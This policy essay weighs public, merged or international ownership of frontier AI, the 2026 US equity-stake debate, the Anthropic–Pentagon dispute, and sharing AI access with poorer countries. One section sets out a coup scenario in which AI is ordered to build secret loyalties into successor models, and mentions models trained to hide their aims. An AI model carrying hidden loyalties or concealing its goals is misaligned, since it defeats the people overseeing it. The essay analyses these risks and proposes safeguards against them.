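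Under Bostrom's model, one or more AI companies would sell shares to people, charities and governments everywhere. The home government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Even rival countries could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each, which would give their leaders a financial reason not to sabotage the companies or race against them regardless of the risks.

The shares needn't all carry the same voting power. In Bostrom's example, some have one vote and others have 1,000. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 10,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have 91% of the votes and 1% of the profits. A government could therefore let the whole world invest while it and its allies kept control.

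Bostrom calculates that open investment would be less unequal than an American takeover. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the worldwide Gini coefficient for its ownership would be 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide shareholdings at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

Both figures describe a world in which most people own almost nothing. The comparison also leaves out what people pay. Americans would get their stake in a national project as citizens, but someone who pays $100 for a share worth $100 has gained nothing yet. Investors do well only if AI is more profitable than the market expected. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

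His model has the advantage of being close to what already exists, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing would bring it closer.

### The case for one project

Suppose two companies are three months apart and each needs six months to test a new model properly. If the leader runs the full tests, a rival that skips them will overtake it. Both will be tempted to cut their tests short, even if both would rather run them in full. A single project with no close rival could take the full six months.

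Having several projects also creates more chances of a serious accident. If each of five projects has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

A single project might protect its weights better, because it could use the government's security services and would have fewer systems to defend. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop organised criminals or a disloyal employee.

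A single project could also waste less compute. Suppose two companies each have 100 chips and use half of them for research. If they are doing the same research, a merged project could do it once with 50 chips, leaving 150 to serve users instead of 100. The saving would be smaller if the two teams had different ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

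Finally, voters would know who was responsible for decisions about access. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, says the world would get "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. A government that owned the model could decide in public to serve hospitals at cost or to give everyone an equal allowance. But a publicly owned project could still be run in secret. Bostrom points out that only a few leaders in Congress knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

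### How much time a merger would buy

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, questions several of these advantages in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but argues that regulation could also reduce some of it, and that companies also compete to look safe, for example by exposing faults in each other's models.

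The effect on competition with China is the larger uncertainty. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get far enough ahead of China to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American model weights. A merged project might also be slower and more bureaucratic.

China's short lag behind the United States at the end of 2026 weakens the case for a merger. A merged American project could lose its lead if it paused for more than about three months, unless the merger had widened the gap or the project's unreleased models were much further ahead. To run six months of tests safely, it would probably need an agreement with China, and regulated companies could also pause under such an agreement.

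Some people think a single project is inevitable because training will become so expensive. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Forethought replies that high costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs $100 billion to train and brings in $300 billion, two companies could each train their own, split the revenue equally and still make $50 billion apiece.

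### Atomic bombs, particles and satellites

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a huge organisation can keep a secret. The project hid the bomb from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it, passed the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was close to a copy. A spy in an AI project could take the finished product itself by copying the weights.

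The closest precedent for MAGIC is the Baruch Plan of June 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and expected other countries to outvote it in the new authority. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

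A similar plan for AI would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. It might be a little easier to agree on, because the United States and China are close enough that neither would be asking the other to accept a permanent disadvantage. But it would be harder to enforce in one respect, because developers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave the politics aside. They point to the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and there is no harmless substitute for the most capable AI.

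CERN is a much more successful example of cooperation, but it shares research rather than a dangerous product. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Criminals would gain little from those results, but a CERN for AI would have to either publish models they could use or keep the models secret from many of the scientists and taxpayers who made them possible. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with an international staff could keep such secrets.

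In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a model based on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network from 1964. Members invested in the satellites, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated at first and gradually gave up power. Intelsat resembles selling access through an API more than CERN does, because a country could make calls through a satellite without being able to copy it.

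MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of an international project would come from a monopoly on building AGI and limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, had no global monopoly, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a rival network. A treaty for AI would need a separate ban on competing projects, and that ban would face the same difficulty that defeated the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy.

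### How a ruler could stop needing other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this check. A single project would make the following sequence easier:

1. The project uses AI to do its own research, and most of the human researchers leave. Few people are then in a position to notice misconduct.
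2. Its head keeps the most capable version for himself and a few colleagues, citing security.
3. He orders the AI to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models build it into their successors.
4. The army and the ministries replace soldiers and officials with AI from the project, because nobody else makes anything as good.
5. He orders the machines to seize power. Soldiers can't refuse because machines have replaced them, and a general strike achieves little if machines can also do the strikers' work.

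A president could openly demand that military AI obey him personally. The whole army wouldn't have to consist of machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

This sequence requires robots that can replace soldiers and AI well beyond what existed when Forethought described it. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, which is some evidence for the third step, but in 2025 that deception was still crude and easy to detect. The argument is that even if nobody is planning a coup today, a government could set up a project for good reasons and later find that its head no longer needed anyone's consent.

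A single project makes this worse because no outsider would understand its models well enough to check them, and no comparable model could monitor them. It would also have less reason to share its best model, because it wouldn't have to compete for customers by selling good models soon and at a reasonable price. Ordinary users might therefore get weaker AI even if nobody attempted a coup. Largely for these reasons, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good.

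### Safeguards for a central project

Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would inspect the model, its training data and the code behind it. Different human teams would control different stages of development, and the project would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that others could detect tampering. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers and divide command of the machines among many officers.

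Sharing access to AI is also a safeguard, though how widely to share it depends on the capability. Forethought would make AI that is good at planning and strategy widely available, so that no politician has a far better adviser than everyone else. It would offer hacking capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons design under the supervision of several government bodies. If a model is too dangerous for the public, giving it to several bodies that watch each other is safer than giving it to one.

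The same idea could limit a central project. The project would train and test new models. It would then have to supply slightly weaker versions to several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would centralise the most dangerous stage while still giving users such as hospitals and students a choice of supplier.

Other countries could hold a veto. In 1943, the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Bostrom suggests a technical version in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending a coded signal. If the data centres needed signals from at least four of nine countries, shutting them down would require six countries to stop sending theirs.

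A leader with enough power could cancel many of these arrangements. Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it was strong enough. It answers that safeguards still help if they are in place early, because some leaders will try to seize power only if they get an easy chance.

### Whether several companies are safer

Competition between projects is harder to cancel than a rule, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse advanced AI. Suppose the head of any leading project has a 1% chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one project. The risk of a successful coup with one project is then 0.5%. With five equal projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is almost 5%, so five projects are safer only if the other projects and the government would defeat at least nine attempts in ten.

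Having five AI companies might well provide protection if their models were equally good, since each company could examine the others' systems and warn the public. The protection would be much weaker if one company got far ahead. Forethought warns that once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. Having five companies also helps little if the army buys all its AI from one of them, or if one president can command all five.

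Having several AI companies divides the danger of concentrated power but doesn't remove it. This is still worthwhile if no company gets far ahead of the others and governments buy from more than one. Chatham House also recommends open models as a remedy, though these spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it.

### The American debate of 2026

American politicians have mostly discussed having the government own part of each AI company instead of merging them. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate its shares to the public fund it had proposed in April. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks.

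Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake, introduced as a bill two weeks later, would give the government much more control. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay in stock. 凤凰网's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税* (2026) adds that the bill covers companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue. The government would have as much representation on each board as the other owners and could block decisions that harmed the public.

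Supporters of public ownership say that taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI and should share the profits. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go beyond stakes, and in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with.

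Opponents include people who rarely agree with each other. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, treats government stakes as "soft" nationalisation and expects officials to start choosing which companies and ideas succeed. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for accepting state ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists.

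A government that owned half of a company's shares would bear half the cost of any safety rule that reduced the company's profits, which is a poor position for a regulator. If it also held half the seats on every company's board, the companies would be less able to check each other or the president. Non-voting shares would avoid this loss of checks and still pay for dividends or access to AI. But money alone wouldn't satisfy Ackerman, because his argument is about control.

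### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government can put heavy pressure on a company without owning it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Tech Times reports. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which marks its products as a danger to the military systems that use them.

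Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

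The government's argument resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalties. A supplier that can alter a model an army depends on does have power over that army. But so does any company that controls a model the army uses, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Audits and a second supplier would address the risk more directly than excluding one company.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in one of Forethought's safeguards. Forethought hopes that contracts between companies and governments will forbid dangerous uses, partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But in this case the government didn't need to rewrite the terms, because it could punish the supplier for insisting on them and buy from a competitor. Elected officials do have a better claim than a company's chief executive to decide how an army fights. Congress could settle the question by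 passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier.

If the government had owned Anthropic, no company could have refused the government's terms. Employees could have objected or resigned, but the government could have replaced them, perhaps eventually with AI.

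## Sharing access between countries

A government that owns an AI company answers to its own voters, but most people who use AI live in other countries. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, so other countries get frontier AI only on terms that those two governments and their companies accept.

### The gap in use and the gap in chips

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the richer Global North had used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. Chips are much less evenly spread. Five American firms hold most of the world's AI compute, and University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres.

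Use is more even because someone in Nairobi can talk to a chatbot that runs in Virginia. But Microsoft counts a person who asks a few questions the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, so the gap in how much AI people use is probably wider than its figures show.

Giving poor countries more access to AI removes only some of the obstacles they face. The figures below, from Dennis and colleagues, date from 2022 to early 2025.

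| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't serve the country | OpenAI excluded China, Iran, Russia, Venezuela and three others from ChatGPT | A change of policy, or open weights |
| Price | ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries | Local prices or subsidies |
| Electricity and internet | 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with about 90% in Europe | Power lines, cables and phone masts |
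| Skills | Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there | Training, and good jobs at home |
| Language | Most leading models work best in English | Local data and adapted models |

Price has become less of an obstacle since then, because ChatGPT now has an unlimited free tier for text and OpenAI sets local prices for its Go plan in some countries. People in rich countries can disguise their location to get lower local prices, which limits how low those prices can go.

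Poor internet access is harder to fix. In one study, only 12% of rural residents in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 47% in its cities. If a donor bought a subscription for every rural resident, only about one in eight could use it. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend paying for basic digital infrastructure immediately. It is useful even to people who never use AI, and it does little to help anyone misuse a model.

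### Why a country would share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing AI between countries. One is to help poorer countries grow. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could improve their clinics, schools and farms. But it could also hurt poor countries, many of which compete by offering cheap labour, because AI may do the same work for less.

Some advocates care more about self-determination, meaning a country's ability to build, choose and regulate its own technology. They worry that a government running its public services on a foreign model will have to do what the supplier wants, and that free subscriptions could deepen this dependence.

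The last motive is self-interest. A leading country can offer access to AI to win allies, open markets for its companies, or persuade others to adopt safety rules. It may also gain directly, since a neighbour with better tools for detecting epidemics is less likely to pass one on.

These motives conflict over control. A government that wants influence will prefer to offer access that it can withdraw, which is what advocates of self-determination fear. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction and present this as sharing.

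### Chips or a hosted model

| What a country receives | What it can do | What the supplier can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| An app or API | Use a finished model, with limited changes | Any use it detects, or all use |
| Time on cloud chips | Run and train its own models | Suspicious jobs, or all use |
| Its own chips | The same, without an outsider watching | Only new deliveries and support |
| Money | Buy any of these, or something else | Only future payments |

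A country with its own chips can train a model in its own language and keep it running whatever the US government decides. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such protection in June, when an American order led the company to switch off its best models. But a government could use chips just as well to spy on its citizens, as could a gang to run an open model whose safeguards it has removed, and outsiders would not see this happening.

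With hosted access, by contrast, the supplier can block a request for help with a weapon and close the account, but it can also use that power to threaten to cut off a health ministry.

Renting chips through the cloud is a compromise. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify the jobs on their machines, which might reveal an attempt to train a dangerous model. Future chips might also have limits built into the hardware, though this still needs a lot of engineering work. Either way, a country gives up some of the independence it wanted by accepting monitoring in return for more capable equipment.

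A country also needs engineers to use donated chips. If most of the engineers it trains move abroad, the chips may sit idle, and paying only to train more engineers may mainly supply staff to companies in California. In that case a hosted model is more useful, even though it gives the country less control.

Giving money avoids most of the misuse problem, but getting rich countries to pay is difficult. The United Nations asks them to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than that.

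### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is a proposal to get the money from companies instead. An AI developer promises now to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The promise has a low expected cost because the company will probably never have to pay. If nobody asks until the money has arrived, shareholders will have a strong reason to refuse.

The rates rise with profits, as in an income tax. In an illustrative version, a company pays:

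- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% on anything above that.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the brackets start at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company that makes $3 trillion would pay 1% of the $1.08 trillion in the second bracket, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the $1.8 trillion in the third, or $360 billion. The total, about $371 billion, would be $45 for each person in the world, or about $530 for each person in extreme poverty.

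A company that made $1 trillion in profit, far more than any company ever has, would pay only $8.8 billion, or about a dollar per person worldwide. At these rates, the clause insures against an extreme outcome and would do almost nothing for poor countries unless that outcome occurred. A company could also keep its profits low by spending everything on chips, so the contract would have to define profit carefully.

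In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues found only one company in the AI supply chain, OpenAI, whose structure required it to give away returns above a threshold. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn and assigned the rest to its nonprofit parent. In an October 2025 restructuring, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares. The shares will be worth something even if AI is only moderately profitable, but the nonprofit has no obligation to spend the money abroad.

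The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, started a project called the Windfall Trust to work out how a fund could hold and distribute such profits. No company yet owes money to such a fund. Someone would also have to decide whether to pay people directly or through their governments, some of which might keep the money.

Dennis and colleagues think directors could justify signing because it improves the company's reputation, but paying out hundreds of billions of dollars might conflict with their duty to shareholders. They suggest making the promise legally binding from the start. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it would owe nothing for now if it signed a clause like the one above.

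### Access in return for safety

A leading country can also offer access to its models in exchange for other countries agreeing to inspections, strict security for weights, or limits on what they train. Without such an offer, a country with no frontier developer might stay out of a safety agreement, because it would have to follow the rules without getting the technology.

The model for sharing access is Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that helped other countries use nuclear energy if they promised not to build weapons with it. Many kept the promise, but India didn't see itself as bound in the way its suppliers intended, and made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Chips carry the same risk, because a recipient can accept them under one set of rules and later follow different ones.

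Sharing might also slow the race to build more powerful models. A country that expects a good share of the benefits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to skip safety tests. But Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that some kinds of sharing speed up the race. If the leader shares its training methods, a country that was too far behind to compete may decide it now has a chance. Sharing money or finished services has less of this effect.

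### Whether the promise would last

Suppose a country expects its own AI programme to bring it $10 billion. The United States offers access worth $15 billion if the country closes the programme. If the access lasts, the country is $5 billion better off, but if the United States withdraws the access, the country has nothing. It should accept only if it thinks the access has a better than two-in-three chance of lasting.

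Now suppose it can pause the programme instead of closing it, and restart it later for a gain of $4 billion. The break-even chance falls to about 55%. An agreement made of small steps that each side can reverse therefore needs less trust than one that requires everything at once.

Both sides may also keep a promise because breaking it would harm them. The United States needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory to get its AI chips, so those countries can retaliate if it cuts them off. Kenya has no similar leverage. Even the Dutch might lose theirs if very advanced AI let the United States make everything at home. A country with that much of a lead could break an agreement with little harm to itself, and inspectors could only report the violation.

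In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The written promise didn't protect Ukraine from Russia, which seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine may have given up less than it seems, though, because it had never had full control of the weapons.

A bargain is safest for the weaker side when that side receives something valuable early that nobody can take back. Chips fit this description, but they are also the easiest thing to misuse. Power lines, internet cables and hospitals are much safer to give. A leading country could pay for these in advance and also provide hosted access to AI, so that recipients would keep a good part of the benefit even if the access ended.

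Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect deals designed by the United States or China to strengthen those two countries. They point to global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research and usually don't get the resulting products in return. For this reason, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a bird flu virus in 2007. Vaccine makers needed those samples, and four years later the World Health Organization's members agreed on rules that linked sharing samples to access to vaccines.

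Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to look for similar bargaining power in AI. They suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand both access and help building its own systems. A deal with India might still leave out smaller countries, unless those countries negotiated together.

### What China and the United States offer

China mostly offers models for free. In July 2026, President Xi promised to promote Chinese open models, help other countries develop AI and train thousands of specialists from the developing world (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). According to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, Beijing presents open models as a "global public good". When Xi spoke, his officials were discussing whether to keep the best models in China.

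The United States mostly offers to sell other countries access to AI. In April 2026, the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies compete for federal support to sell packages of chips, models and software abroad. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the programme may succeed only if it gives buyers more control, because so many governments now want it. The State Department also runs Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI and chip supplies and try to depend less on China.

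The American government has given away much less. In 2024 it announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, the same amount that Anthropic promised in credits to its first Glasswing partners alone.

Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the June order against Anthropic's foreign users made the American offer harder to sell, as did cheap Chinese models that were catching up. Buyers of an American package get a stronger model and technical support. But they have now seen that Washington can switch such a model off without warning, and neither the United States nor China offers a guarantee against that.

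### Data centres in return for access

Leicht thinks America's allies should get such a guarantee by contract. An ally would offer an American company cheap electricity for a data centre, and the company would promise to always provide the ally with its frontier models. If the company broke the promise, the ally could cut off the power and leave the data centre's chips idle. If the US government ordered the company to break the promise, the company would lobby against the order to protect its investment.

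The strength of the threat depends on the size of the data centre. If it holds 20,000 H100 chips, which would each rent for about $20,000 a year, cutting the power would cost the company about $400 million a year. That is enough to discourage the company from breaking its word for convenience, but probably not enough to make it defy its own government. Ten allies that each hosted a data centre of this size could together threaten a loss of $4 billion a year.

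A shortage of chips makes the threat stronger, since the company can't easily replace the ones it loses. But the ally would lose its income from the data centre, and the company would want a better price to cover the risk. American developers would also worry about thieves copying the weights, so Leicht advises would-be hosts to improve their security first.

The contract would have to define access, because otherwise a company could claim to have kept its word by offering a small allowance six months late. A useful guarantee would state how soon after American customers the ally gets each model, and how much the ally may use it.

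OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates is broadly similar. The country is hosting a very large data centre, and OpenAI said it would make ChatGPT available nationwide. In the public announcement, OpenAI didn't promise to provide each new frontier model by a certain date. Few countries have as much money and energy to bargain with as the Emirates.

### Home-grown models

A country can also build its own model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, or join others in an international laboratory. Leicht doesn't think middle powers can build frontier systems by themselves today, though he wants them to keep some ability to build in case everything else fails.

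Others reacted to the June order by promoting alternatives. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model within two days, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio built its model on Alibaba's Qwen. The city can keep and modify the model, but it will need Alibaba or another developer to publish a better base model when this one is out of date.

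### Relying on Chinese open models

For most countries, open weights are the cheapest protection against being cut off from advanced AI, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Lawfare compares them to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold to Ethiopia. Ethiopia later needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a strong bargaining position. A country that takes the free weights may also get its chips, cloud services and support from China, and then find it hard to switch to suppliers elsewhere.

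The comparison fits some users better than others. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on Nvidia chips can replace it with an American open model in a few weeks. A ministry that buys a complete Chinese system, and whose staff know no other, is closer to Ethiopia's position. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to study how people deploy these models before making policy about them.

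The supply of new models is a bigger risk. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the export controls China proposed in October as a possible shift away from its long-standing support for open models. The proposed controls target top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). These are the models a country would most want as substitutes for American ones.

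The draft is milder than that suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it excludes technology that is already public, and that the commerce ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports. Countries would therefore keep every model they have downloaded, but they can't count on getting the next one. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that Beijing will find openness harder to reconcile with security as its models approach the frontier.

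If China stopped publishing open models, most users could manage with American ones, which are only a few months behind, as long as American developers kept releasing them.

A government can use hosted frontier models for difficult work and keep an open model such as K3 ready for essential services. Renting the chips to run K3 would cost about $480,000 a year, which even a poor country's government could afford. It would have to rent them at home or from a provider that wouldn't join in a cut-off, and employ a few engineers who had practised switching to the open model. The tax office and the hospitals could then keep working through another order like June's, though with a somewhat weaker model.
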